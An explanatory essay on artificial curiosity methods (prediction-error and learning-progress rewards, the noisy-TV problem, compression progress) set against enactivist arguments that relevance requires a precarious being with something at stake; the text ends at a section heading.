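# Curiosity, novelty search and models of interestingness as substitutes for having something at stake

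## What having a stake is supposed to do

In artificial intelligence, curiosity is a family of methods for choosing what to explore when nobody has set a task. Some reward a learning program for encountering surprises, or for getting better at predicting things. Novelty search, a kind of evolutionary search, keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. More recently, engineers have asked language models which of several possible tasks a person would find interesting. Each method uses a number or a language model's answer in place of a judgement that people and animals make all day about what is worth bothering with.

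Some philosophers of mind think curiosity, novelty search and models of interestingness can't substitute for having a stake, meaning something to lose. They argue that a thing can be worth pursuing only for a being that has a stake, and in the strictest version of the view that stake must be the being's own existence. The view comes mostly from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that took its name from the 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. Enactivists treat thinking as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings, rather than as a brain's processing of stored descriptions of the world.

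### The relevance problem

Enactivists want the stake to solve what philosophers call the relevance problem, which is how an agent picks out, from everything that is true, the little that matters to what it is doing or needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* explains the difficulty with a robot that has to take a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The robot stores its knowledge as a list of sentences about things such as the cup's location, the room's temperature, the teapot's colour and today's date. Once the cup is out, the sentence about its location is false and the robot has to change it. The room's temperature is the same as before, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

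The robot can check every sentence in a short list, but if it knew about as much as a person, it would have to go through an enormous list every time it turned a motor. Programmers usually have it revise only the facts that the action obviously affects. This fails when someone later relies on a fact that should have been revised but wasn't, such as one about the spoon.

It is hard to make a robot consider only the relevant facts, because relevance depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now somewhere it can be filled. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that a patch of shelf is now bare. A programmer could write rules for which facts matter in which context, but then the robot has to recognise the context, and it can only do that by picking out the relevant features of its situation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".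 Faster lookup doesn't solve this. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but that leaves open how a system would work out that those were the things to look up.

In that story, somebody has told the robot to make tea. Without that instruction, the problem is much worse. The robot could count the floor tiles, learn to stack saucers, time the dripping tap or figure out the window latch. All of these would produce true facts without end, and nothing in the list of sentences ranks one activity above another.

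### From precariousness to relevance

The enactive answer starts from the fact that living things fall apart if they stop maintaining themselves. In a single cell, the metabolism builds the membrane and the membrane keeps the metabolism from leaking away, so neither lasts without the other. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call such an organisation precarious, meaning that each process in it would break down without others, so the whole has to keep remaking itself.

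According to the philosopher Hans Jonas, a feedback device exists whether or not it is running, whereas for an organism "to be going is its very existence". Froese and Ziemke (2009) quote this passage in *Enactive artificial intelligence* and summarize the contrast by saying that living things have "being by doing". A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, but an animal whose operations have all ceased is no longer a living being.

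On this argument, if a thing must keep acting to exist, some events help it keep going and others hinder it. Those events are good or bad for it without an observer having to declare them so. A feature of its surroundings is relevant when it bears on whether the thing can keep going. Many things correlate with a bacterium's inner state, and Kiverstein and colleagues call these correlations information. Food is also relevant to the bacterium, because the bacterium needs it to survive.

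Enactivists themselves found a gap in this argument. Life and death are all-or-nothing. Froese and Ziemke observe that self-production alone therefore supports only one crude norm, that every event is fine unless it destroys you, and an event that destroys you leaves nobody for it to matter to. This norm can't explain how things could get worse for you while you are still alive, or why one threat could be more urgent than another.

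In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a repair, which he called adaptivity. In the simplest case, a creature has one vital variable, energy E, and dies when E reaches zero. A merely robust creature tolerates a range of values of E. When E is low, an adaptive creature also responds differently to a fall than to a rise, and acts to slow or reverse a fall before E reaches zero. Di Paolo's general definition, which covers any number of variables, requires that a system near the boundary of the states it can survive should, at least in some circumstances, distinguish tendencies towards the boundary from tendencies away from it, and act to turn the first kind into the second. With adaptivity, the creature's situation can be slightly bad or very bad. The standard example is a bacterium that swims towards food and away from substances that block its metabolism.

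Froese and Ziemke turned these ideas into two design principles for artificial agents:

- *Constitutive autonomy*: the system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
- *Adaptivity*: the system must actively regulate its dealings with the environment in relation to a viability constraint, meaning a limit it has to stay within.

They hold that an agent needs both before anything can be meaningful from its own point of view, but they don't claim that the two are enough. They call constitutive autonomy the "hard problem" of enactive AI, with good reason. The requirement seems to rule out designing an agent directly or evolving one in simulation, because either way a person has specified in advance what the individual is. An engineer would instead have to set up conditions in which an agent forms by itself.

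The argument is hard to fault as an account of why food matters to a bacterium. But Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that the step from a precarious existence to a meaningful perspective doesn't follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is. The argument is also harder to apply to the many things people find interesting that have no bearing on staying alive, such as chess problems.

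Kiverstein and colleagues respond that stable patterns of sensing and acting can also sustain themselves, and that this "sensorimotor autonomy" can ground values and goals much as metabolism does. It is also easier to engineer than a metabolism. But a robot built this way risks losing a habit rather than its life, and it is less obvious why the loss of a habit should be bad for anybody.

### The case against values from a designer

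Engineers naturally try to give a robot needs, and Froese and Ziemke discuss one with two extra inputs that supposedly encode hunger and thirst. The inputs change what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think they only complicate the path from sensors to motors, and that "hunger" is a label the observer supplies. Similarly, a thermostat's goal belongs to whoever designed it.

Froese and Ziemke's best example adapts a thought experiment by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who wanted a definition of cognition that could include non-living things. Bourgine and Stewart imagined a robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off the edge, and they counted it as cognitive as long as it met that constraint. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. By the same definition, the robot now stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle,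 although the crossing matters only to the experimenter.

The example is slightly unfair, because a fall might wreck the robot and crossing the middle won't. An enactivist can reply that even a fall doesn't threaten the robot in the required sense, because the robot was never maintaining itself.

A sceptic might also ask why an animal's hunger is its own and a robot's is not, since natural selection gave the animal its hunger. The enactive answer is based on how a system is organised now, wherever it came from, which is how Froese and Ziemke classify systems. An animal that never acts on its hunger stops existing.

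Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) take the strictest position in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They argue that an agent for which nothing is good or bad cannot realise what is relevant to it, and that "true internal motivation can only arise from precariousness". They place algorithms in a "small world", where a formal scheme defines the objects and problems in advance, whereas organisms live in a large and ill-defined one. On their account, an algorithm therefore never faces the problem of working out what is relevant.

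They also say that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that the rules of their small world don't already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". Whether this claim can be tested depends on what "implicitly" covers. If it covers anything that a program's rules might eventually lead to, no discovery by a program could count against the claim. If it covers less, the claim is a prediction that people can check by looking at what programs find.

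### Selection and concern

Many engineers never wanted the robot to care about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosophical objections don't apply if the aim is simply to make more useful programs. Froese and Ziemke, whose criticism is of models of natural minds, allow in their abstract that the missing ingredient might not be relevant from an engineering perspective. The life-based view also has rivals within theory. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, describe a recent push to treat intelligence as a set of processes that living things can carry out but that aren't exclusive to them.

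On the rival view, a well-chosen internal signal can perhaps do all the selecting that a stake does, and nothing beyond selecting is needed. Suppose the kitchen robot keeps a score for each activity that rises while practice is improving the robot's performance and falls when it isn't. The robot would drop the tile-counting fairly soon and stick with the saucers for a while. If its choices over the years turned out as good as a curious animal's, a stake would seem to have added nothing.

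In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge take a middle position. They propose a computed signal called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's possible actions can influence what it later senses, but they grant that empowerment won't by itself make an agent precarious.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is one of two papers from that year that treat the stake itself as something to engineer.

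It proposes that battery depletion, sensor damage or irreversible failure at a task could give an artificial agent "endogenous stakes" if engineers build them into its control system rather than only describing them in text. It also warns that a self-preserving system can be dangerous. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) lists precariousness among the conditions that engineers can build and inspect. In its account, homeostatic agents, which must keep variables such as energy within a safe range, are precarious, but persistent personal agents that work through language are not. A battery gauge would not meet Froese and Ziemke's standard, for the reason given above about flat batteries.

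Much of this argument conflates whether a signal picks out what is worth pursuing (the selection question) with whether anything matters to the system itself as a result (the concern question). The answers can differ. A program might choose very well even though nothing matters to it, while a bacterium, if enactivists are right, has a real concern but very little range in what it can select.

Selection and concern also require different evidence. Watching what a system explores tells you about selection. On the enactive account, concern depends on how the system is organised, so no maze score can settle whether a system has it. Enactivism is more than a thesis about inner life because it includes a testable claim that the two are linked: a system without concern will select badly once it leaves the narrow settings people prepared for it.

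### Reward, and who sets the criteria

Many of the signals in dispute come from reinforcement learning. The *agent* is the part that learns and acts, and the *environment* is everything it acts on and receives observations from. After each action the agent receives a number called a *reward*, and it learns to make the total over time large. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. A designer usually decides what earns reward, such as one point per cup of tea. The program instead computes an *intrinsic reward* from the agent's own predictions, learning or control, with no outside task score.

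Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, use this framework to make the enactive criticism more precise. They distinguish an agent's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from the origin of the criteria it uses, and assess the main kinds of AI on both. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

| Kind of system | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
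|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No, it needs human labels | The data set and its labels |
| Language models | No, they need an outside signal | Patterns in human text |
| Classical planning | It only checks whether set conditions hold | Goals that people specify in advance |
| Control systems | Yes, but only its distance from the target right now | A target or cost function from outside |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, including delayed consequences | A reward function from outside |
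| Intrinsic motivation | Yes | Less rigidly fixed in advance, but not fully the agent's own |

The verdict on language models fits their training on next-word prediction, but developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, which moves them some way down the table.

The last row matters most for curiosity. Two robots with the same intrinsic reward can pursue quite different things because their experiences differ, but a person wrote the rule that learning is worth pursuing. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense remains unrealised. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent. It could mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact, or perhaps preserving the skills it has learned.

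This looks like a serious gap for the concern question, but it matters much less for the selection question, because a good rule for choosing is good no matter who wrote it.

### Working without human precedent

A system can appear to select what matters by copying people. Human precedent means the earlier choices, texts and judgements that show what people counted as worthwhile. A system that draws on them has borrowed relevance, because its standard of what matters comes from people and not from its own situation. For example, a language model might rank tasks by what people tend to find interesting. Borrowing can work very well. The harder test is a situation nobody has been in, such as a simulated world with made-up physics or a robot body unlike any animal's. To select without human precedent, a signal has to guide the system to what is worth pursuing there without labels, ratings, demonstrations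 or human writing.

A person still has to choose what the system measures. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated how much this choice matters with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so flicking the switch changes whether every particle in the universe is a fridgeon. A robot that looked for actions with as many new effects as possible, and had fridgeons on its list of features, would keep switching the fridge on and off. Any designer would leave fridgeons off the list, but that is a human judgement about relevance, made before the robot has moved.

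The same applies to tasks. If the kitchen robot chooses from a list of forty sensible chores, it will appear to have decent taste even if it picks at random. The amount of human input varies. Raw camera pixels contain less of it than a hand-picked list of object positions, and that list contains less than a language model's ranking of what to try next. So when a curious machine finds something worthwhile, it helps to check how much of the choosing its designer had already done.

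## Rewarding prediction error

Prediction error is the difference between what an agent's model predicted and what the agent then observed. The simplest kind of artificial curiosity uses that difference as the reward, so the agent gets the most reward where its predictions are worst.

The agent has two parts that learn. The *model* guesses what the agent will observe next, given what it observes now and what it is about to do. The *policy* chooses the actions. Both go through the same loop at every step:

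1. The policy chooses an action, and the model predicts the next observation.
2. The agent acts and receives the real observation.
3. The program measures how far the prediction was from the observation, and gives that number to the policy as its reward.
4. The program adjusts the model so that its error would be smaller if the same thing happened again.

The policy therefore learns to reach places where the model predicts poorly, and each visit improves the model's predictions there. When this works, the reward for a place shrinks as the predictions improve, and the policy moves on to places the model still predicts poorly.

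The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described systems like this in 1990 and 1991. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, sums up the rule as giving reward whenever the model's expectations and reality don't match, and says that the controller gets "bored" with a situation once the model has learned it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write his reward as

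rₜ = ‖θₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, θₜ(sₜ, aₜ) is the model's prediction, and sₜ₊₁ is what came next. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and observed numbers. The formula has no term for food, danger, a task or human opinion, so an engineer could in principle use it anywhere, including in places no person has been.

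In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) wrote that the early work on rewarding prediction error "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that the model would improve wherever its error was high. His 1991 paper had already pointed out that if part of the environment is random, the controller will keep returning to it because the model will keep predicting it incorrectly.

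### A corridor, a puzzle and a screen of noise

Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose a robot has a camera with 100 pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). Its model predicts a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and to keep the sums simple, the prediction error is just the total of the 100 gaps between guess and pixel. The robot can visit three places:

- A corridor that it has mastered. The error there is always 1.
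- A room with a sliding-block puzzle that follows fixed rules. The model's first guesses are mostly wrong and the error is 80, but each visit removes a fifth of what is left.
- A screen that sets every pixel to black or white at random. The model can do no better than to guess 0.5 for each pixel, which is always off by exactly a half, so the error is 50 on every visit.

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
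|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Puzzle | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 357 |
| Noise | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 |

The puzzle gives the larger reward at first, but a fourth visit would give only 41, while the screen always gives 50. A robot that always goes where it expects the largest error will leave the puzzle after three visits, with about half of the original error remaining, and watch static from then on. More time doesn't help, because the total reward from the puzzle can never exceed 400, while the total from the screen has no limit.

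The puzzle's error is *reducible*, or epistemic, uncertainty. It comes from the agent's ignorance, and more experience removes it. The screen's error is *irreducible*, or aleatoric. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines this as uncertainty that comes from randomness in the environment or the sensors and that even infinite data wouldn't remove. The reward for prediction error counts both kinds equally. On its third visit to the puzzle the robot earns 51, almost the same as at the screen, although there is plenty left to learn about the puzzle and nothing to learn about the static. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the same failure and notes that the common remedies all make a thing uninteresting once there is nothing new to learn from it. One remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the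 fall in the error, rather than the size of the error.

Schmidhuber adds in his 2005 account that a predictor with too little computing power has the same trouble even without true randomness. If the puzzle's rules are too complicated for the robot's model, its error on the puzzle stays high, as it does on static. So whether an error can be reduced in practice depends partly on the predictor.

Bhaskara and Wang ran an experiment close to the three rooms, in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. They ran each method five times for 35,000 steps, then measured how well the model predicted the learnable half. An agent that wandered at random ended with an average error of 2.35, while the agent rewarded for prediction error ended with 7.11. Guessing 0.5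 for every pixel gives about 7.07, so the rewarded agent had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. It had stopped visiting those cells within the first few thousand steps.

This set-up somewhat disadvantages the curious agent, which starts on the noisy side, and favours the random one, since the grid has no walls to get stuck behind. Even so, the curious agent chose worse than the random one, so its signal failed badly at selection.

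### Keeping only what the agent can affect

Many things a real camera sees are unpredictable, like the noisy screen. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf to the pixel, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would keep its camera on the tree forever, although the leaves don't affect it.

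"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" sorts the causes of change in an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control that can still affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it doesn't control that don't affect it (such as moving leaves). Curiosity should cover the first two and ignore the third.

To get there without listing the contents of every environment by hand, Pathak and colleagues train a network on a side task. The network looks at two successive observations and has to work out which action the agent took in between. It must keep whatever reveals the action, such as the way the whole view shifts when the agent turns. It has no reason to keep the leaves. The compressed description that it ends up with, written φ(s), is a set of *features* of the situation s. A second network then predicts the next features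 from the current features and the action, and its error becomes the reward:

rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

φ̂ is the prediction, φ is the first network's output for the real observation, and η is a positive scaling constant.

Under this method, a thing counts as relevant if it has to do with the agent's own actions. The idea is clever, but it doesn't quite sort things the way Pathak and colleagues wanted. The car that might run the agent over doesn't help the network work out which button the agent pressed, so training does little to make the network represent it. A follow-up that Pathak co-wrote, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), concedes that such features may miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

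One of the 2017 tests used a nine-room maze from the shooting game Doom, with a single reward for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest, the agent without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent solved the maze in about two thirds of runs. With the 270-step start, Pathak and colleagues then covered 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with action-based features still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

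They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies along the way. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. Because it always fell in, it never saw the other side and got no hint that there was anything there to be curious about.

When Pathak and colleagues moved the agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 with no further training. But after more training on that level, with curiosity as the only reward, the average dropped to about 98. The agent had already learned the part of the level before a hard obstacle, so its reward fell to almost nothing and its skills slowly decayed. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. An animal that ran out of surprises would still need to eat, so it would have a reason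 to stay in practice.

### Games with no score

In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested the same kind of curiosity on a much larger scale, in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a Pong game in which curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, two mazes and two physics simulations. They didn't use the score to train the agents, only as a rough measure afterwards of how well curiosity had worked.

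They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn much about how to play well from it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can get a high score even if its only reward is one point for every moment it stays alive.

With action-based features, the curious agents scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. With features from an untrained network, they did so in 70%, which is surprisingly close. (An appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training run.) Agents rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels did badly everywhere. In Mario, an agent trained on far more parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses. In Pong, two curious agents playing each other kept up rallies so long that they broke the emulator.

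These results were striking for agents that never saw a score. But beating a random agent is a low standard, and the curious agents failed to meet it in at least a quarter of the games. In a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random. In ordinary Pong, episodes got longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximizing bounces instead of points. This is hard to call a mistake, since nobody had told the agent that points mattered, but it shows that a game score is an awkward way to grade curiosity.

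### Avoiding death because it is boring

The curious agents also tended to avoid dying, although they got no penalty for it and no signal that a game was over. According to Burda and colleagues, these agents treat death like any other event and avoid it only when it leads to something predictable. Dying sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little reward there. In Breakout, for example, running out of lives brings back the full wall of bricks.

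The agent avoids dying because death returns it to a restart screen it can already predict, though its caution makes it look as if it has something to lose. If each death instead dropped it into a new level that was more surprising than carrying on, then, judging by the reward formula, the same agent with the same rule would probably learn to jump off the nearest ledge as often as possible. Burda and colleagues didn't test this.

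Nothing ends for the agent when its character dies. Its networks carry over into the next game with everything they have learned, and the training method adds up future rewards without stopping at the death. Like the robot with a flat battery, the agent isn't precarious, so by the enactive standard it has no stake.

The agent can lose access to parts of the game it can't yet predict, and a defender could reply that this gives it something at stake. It is a stake only in a weak sense, because the agent would collect less reward but still exist, and less reward is bad only by a rule that a designer picked. This won't persuade someone who already thinks reward is enough for things to matter. The experiment does show, however, that watching a system protect itself isn't enough to conclude that it cares about itself.

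These results favor the engineers on the selection question. In these games, a reward signal that made no reference to survival produced much of the caution one would expect from an agent with something at stake. This worked because the games' designers had made death predictable, so dying earned the agent little reward.

### What the game designers had already chosen

Burda and colleagues suspect that this help from designers extends well beyond the effects of dying in a game. They write that game designers are very good at setting up a curriculum that guides players through a game, and compare them to architects, urban planners and gardeners. A player in Mario has to make progress to see new scenery and new enemies, so looking for novelty and playing well are nearly the same activity.

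The agents saw no scores, labels or demonstrations, but human precedent still entered the experiment through the game levels, which designers had built by making a long series of judgements about what would be fun to see next. The 75% figure therefore reflects both the curiosity signal and the designers' work, and there is no obvious way to separate their contributions. A forest or a box of machine parts isn't arranged this way, so whatever is hardest to predict there may not be worth reaching.

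The physics simulations are better evidence on this point, since they have no levels. In one, a simulated ant with eight controllable joints learned something like a walk with curiosity as its only reward. In the other, a paddle learned to intercept and strike two balls. The ant result is hard to quantify because the ant can wander in any direction, which makes distance along the track a poor measure of how well it walks. Burda and colleagues mostly refer readers to a video.

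### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers call the trap of the random screen the *noisy-TV problem*. It was a common thought experiment, but Burda and colleagues hadn't run into the problem in the games, so they built a television to test it.

Burda and colleagues put an agent in a maze of nine rooms. It started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without curiosity the agent never found the goal in any trial, but with curiosity it typically ended up reaching it every time. They then added a TV to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, with both action-based and untrained features. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs, but they also had an outside reward for getting there, which a purely curious agent wouldn't have.

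The white-noise test from the year before suggested that the action-based features would filter out the TV. They probably failed because the white noise flickered whatever the agent did, whereas the TV changes when the agent presses the button. A new picture on the TV is therefore strong evidence of which action the agent took, and the network learns to keep such evidence. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, sets up the same trap in several simulated worlds. It describes the agent as having full control over when the distraction changes and none over what appears, so the agent can keep producing new prediction errors without going anywhere.

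Hou and colleagues measured how much this harms action-based features. They used a standard simulation of a car in a valley, divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached. In the normal version, the agent reached 90.9% of them, averaged over five runs. When they added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, coverage fell to 12.8%.

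The filter that Pathak and colleagues proposed thus screens out moving leaves, which the agent can't affect, but not noise that the agent can produce with a remote control. What an agent can affect is a reasonable first guess at what matters to it, but that includes a button that only makes noise.

### Curiosity about something in particular

People rarely get stuck watching television static, perhaps partly because human curiosity is often about a particular question. Psychologists call this *specific curiosity*, which George Loewenstein described as "the desire for a particular piece of information". They contrast it with exploring to relieve boredom.

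In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), Ady, Shariff and colleagues survey research on human and animal curiosity and pick out properties that machines mostly lack. One is that specific curiosity is directed at something the learner knows it doesn't know. If a novel mentions a splash of dark fluid on an otherwise clean wall, you can wonder how it got there because you already understand fluids and walls well enough to know what an answer would look like. Another is that this curiosity stops when you get the answer. A third is that people seek out situations that will make them curious again, as when someone finishes a good novel and goes back to the bookstore for a different one.

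Ady and colleagues argue that learners built on the existing frameworks for machine curiosity would not show the full range of this behaviour. An agent rewarded for prediction error, for example, would get a large reward on the page of a detective story that reveals the murderer, because its model failed to predict it. If the agent reread the page, it would get a slightly smaller reward, and it could keep rereading until its model had learned the page. The same thing happens in the puzzle room, where the error takes many visits to wear off. The fading reward gives the agent a kind of boredom, but it never had a question, so no page could count as the answer and end the search.

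Some of these problems look fixable. Ady and colleagues built a simple learning agent for a grid world where some locations induce curiosity and targets satisfy it. They report that giving the agent three of their five properties was enough to produce behaviour like the reader's, including returning to the "bookstore". But the designers chose which locations induce curiosity.

Outside such a grid, the agent would have to decide for itself which of the many gaps in its knowledge are worth closing. You probably don't know how many tiles are on your kitchen floor, and you may not care even after noticing this. Researchers disagree about why some gaps make people curious and others don't. Ady and colleagues list several theories, among them the philosopher Ilhan Inan's view that being aware of a gap leads to curiosity only when there is also "a certain kind of interest" in it. An enactivist would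 say that this interest requires having something at stake. Prediction error can't supply it, since a wrong guess about the tiles earns the same reward as an equally wrong guess about the butler.

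## Rewarding learning and compression progress

An agent can escape the trap of the random screen if it is rewarded for learning progress, meaning the fall in its model's error, instead of the error itself. If the error in some place was 80 on the last visit and is 64 now, the agent gets a reward of 16. If the error hasn't changed, the agent gets nothing, however large the error is.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes making this change in 1991 by adding a second network that learned to predict how much the first one would change. Static gave the first network wildly varying targets but left it much the same in the long run, and the second network could learn to predict that.

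Here are the corridor, the puzzle and the screen of noise again, with the fall in error between one visit and the next as the reward:

| Visits | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 16.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 69.3 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

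The noise gave a total reward of 500 over ten visits under the old rule and now gives none, so the puzzle is more rewarding. The puzzle's reward falls below 1 by the fifteenth visit, and its total can never exceed 80, the amount of error there was to remove.

The new rule also tends to put easy things before hard ones. Suppose a second, harder puzzle starts with an error of 90, and each visit removes only a twentieth of what is left. The old rule would send the robot there first, because 90 is more than 80. Under the new rule, the second visit to the hard puzzle is worth 4.5, so a robot that knew these figures would visit the easy puzzle seven times before switching to the hard one.

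### Comparing like with like

A robot can also lower its error without learning anything, by moving to a place where its error is lower. If it walks from the screen, where the error is 50, to the corridor, where the error is 1, its error drops by 49, about three times the best reward the puzzle ever offers. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) that a robot rewarded for such drops will seek out sudden switches between activities instead of getting better at any of them.

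Their program therefore sorts the robot's experiences into regions, and compares errors only within a region. It starts with a single region and splits it whenever too many examples have piled up, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes on each side as alike as possible. Nobody tells the robot what the regions are. Each one has its own predictor and its own list of past errors, and the learning progress in region n is

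Lₙ(t) = ⟨eₙ(t − τ)⟩ − ⟨eₙ(t)⟩

Here eₙ is the squared prediction error in that region, t is the number of examples the region has received, and the angle brackets mean an average over roughly the last 25 errors. The gap τ is typically 15 examples. The reward is negative if the predictions are getting worse.

The averaging matters because random changes in error can look like learning. If the model guessed black or white for each pixel instead of 0.5, its error on the noise would still average 50 but would typically rise or fall by about 7 between two visits. A chance drop of 7 would give a larger reward than the puzzle does after five visits. Averaging shrinks the typical false signal to about 1, but the robot needs dozens of examples before the measurement is reliable.

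Oudeyer and colleagues tested the program on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot chose its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, and tried to predict its distance from the toy. In one range of pitch, the toy moved at random, so the robot couldn't learn to predict the distance. In another, the toy jumped to the robot, so the distance was always about zero and easy to predict. In the third, the toy stood still and the distance depended on how the robot drove, which was harder to predict but learnable. The robot had no built-in information about the three ranges.

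For about 250 steps the robot made all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on the easy range and later switched to the harder one, where it spent 85% of its time. It spent the rest on random actions, which the program includes so that the robot keeps sampling everything. At first a robot that acted purely at random was ahead on the harder activity, because the curious robot was still practicing the easy one. Over 100 runs, though, the curious robot mastered the harder activity about 2.6 times faster and ended with slightly better predictions.

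This is good evidence that robots rewarded for learning progress can find what is learnable without labels or demonstrations, but not that they can find what is worth learning, because in this room the two were the same. The toy was the only thing there, and Oudeyer and colleagues scored the robots on the part of the problem that the researchers already knew was interesting.

### Information gain and compression progress

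Another way to avoid unfair comparisons is to test an older and a newer version of the model on the same stretch of data. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a working draft of a research agenda, defines the reward like this:

r = L(θ_old; D) − L(θ_new; D)

D is the recent data, θ_old and θ_new are the model just before and just after an update, and L is the model's total loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. If L uses base-2 logarithms, it is also the number of bits needed to write down the data with the model's help, because a model that predicts well allows short codes for what it expects.

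*Information gain* measures how much an observation changed the agent's beliefs. If p(h) is the probability the agent gave to hypothesis h beforehand, and q(h) the probability afterwards, the gain is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(h) log₂ [q(h) / p(h)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the robot thinks eight sets of rules for the puzzle are equally likely and one move rules out six of them, the gain is 2 bits. A screen of static gives no gain once the agent believes it is random. Each picture had only a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of appearing, so it is very surprising in the traditional sense, but it doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

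*Compression progress* covers everything the agent has ever observed. Schmidhuber's agent stores its whole history h and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces it. Its reward is the number of bits saved:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

Here p(t) and p(t+1) are the old and new compressors, and C is the length of the full description, including the compressor itself. If the history takes 10,000 bits, and the agent finds a rule that takes 300 bits to state and leaves 6,000 bits of detail, the reward is 10,000 − (300 + 6,000) = 3,700 bits. Schmidhuber gives Newton's law of gravity as an example, because a very short formula shortens the record of every falling apple.

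These three signals overlap, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that none of them fully contains another. They come apart in cases like these:

| Signal | Reward for memorising a list of random digits | If the model gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Positive, since the errors on the list disappear | Negative |
| Information gain | Positive, since each digit changes a belief | Still positive if beliefs changed |
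| Compression progress | About zero, since the model grows by as much as the data shrinks | Negative |

An agent that sees a fair coin land heads five times in a row may become convinced that the coin is biased. This change in belief counts as information gain even though it makes the agent's predictions worse.

Compression progress also depends on which patterns the compressor can find. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, so a screen showing them would give it no more reward than static. A compressor that searches through programs could find a short one that generates all the digits, and earn a very large reward. No general method finds the shortest program for given data, so every real system uses an approximation, and what it finds interesting depends on the approximation it uses.

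### A measurement with simulated robots

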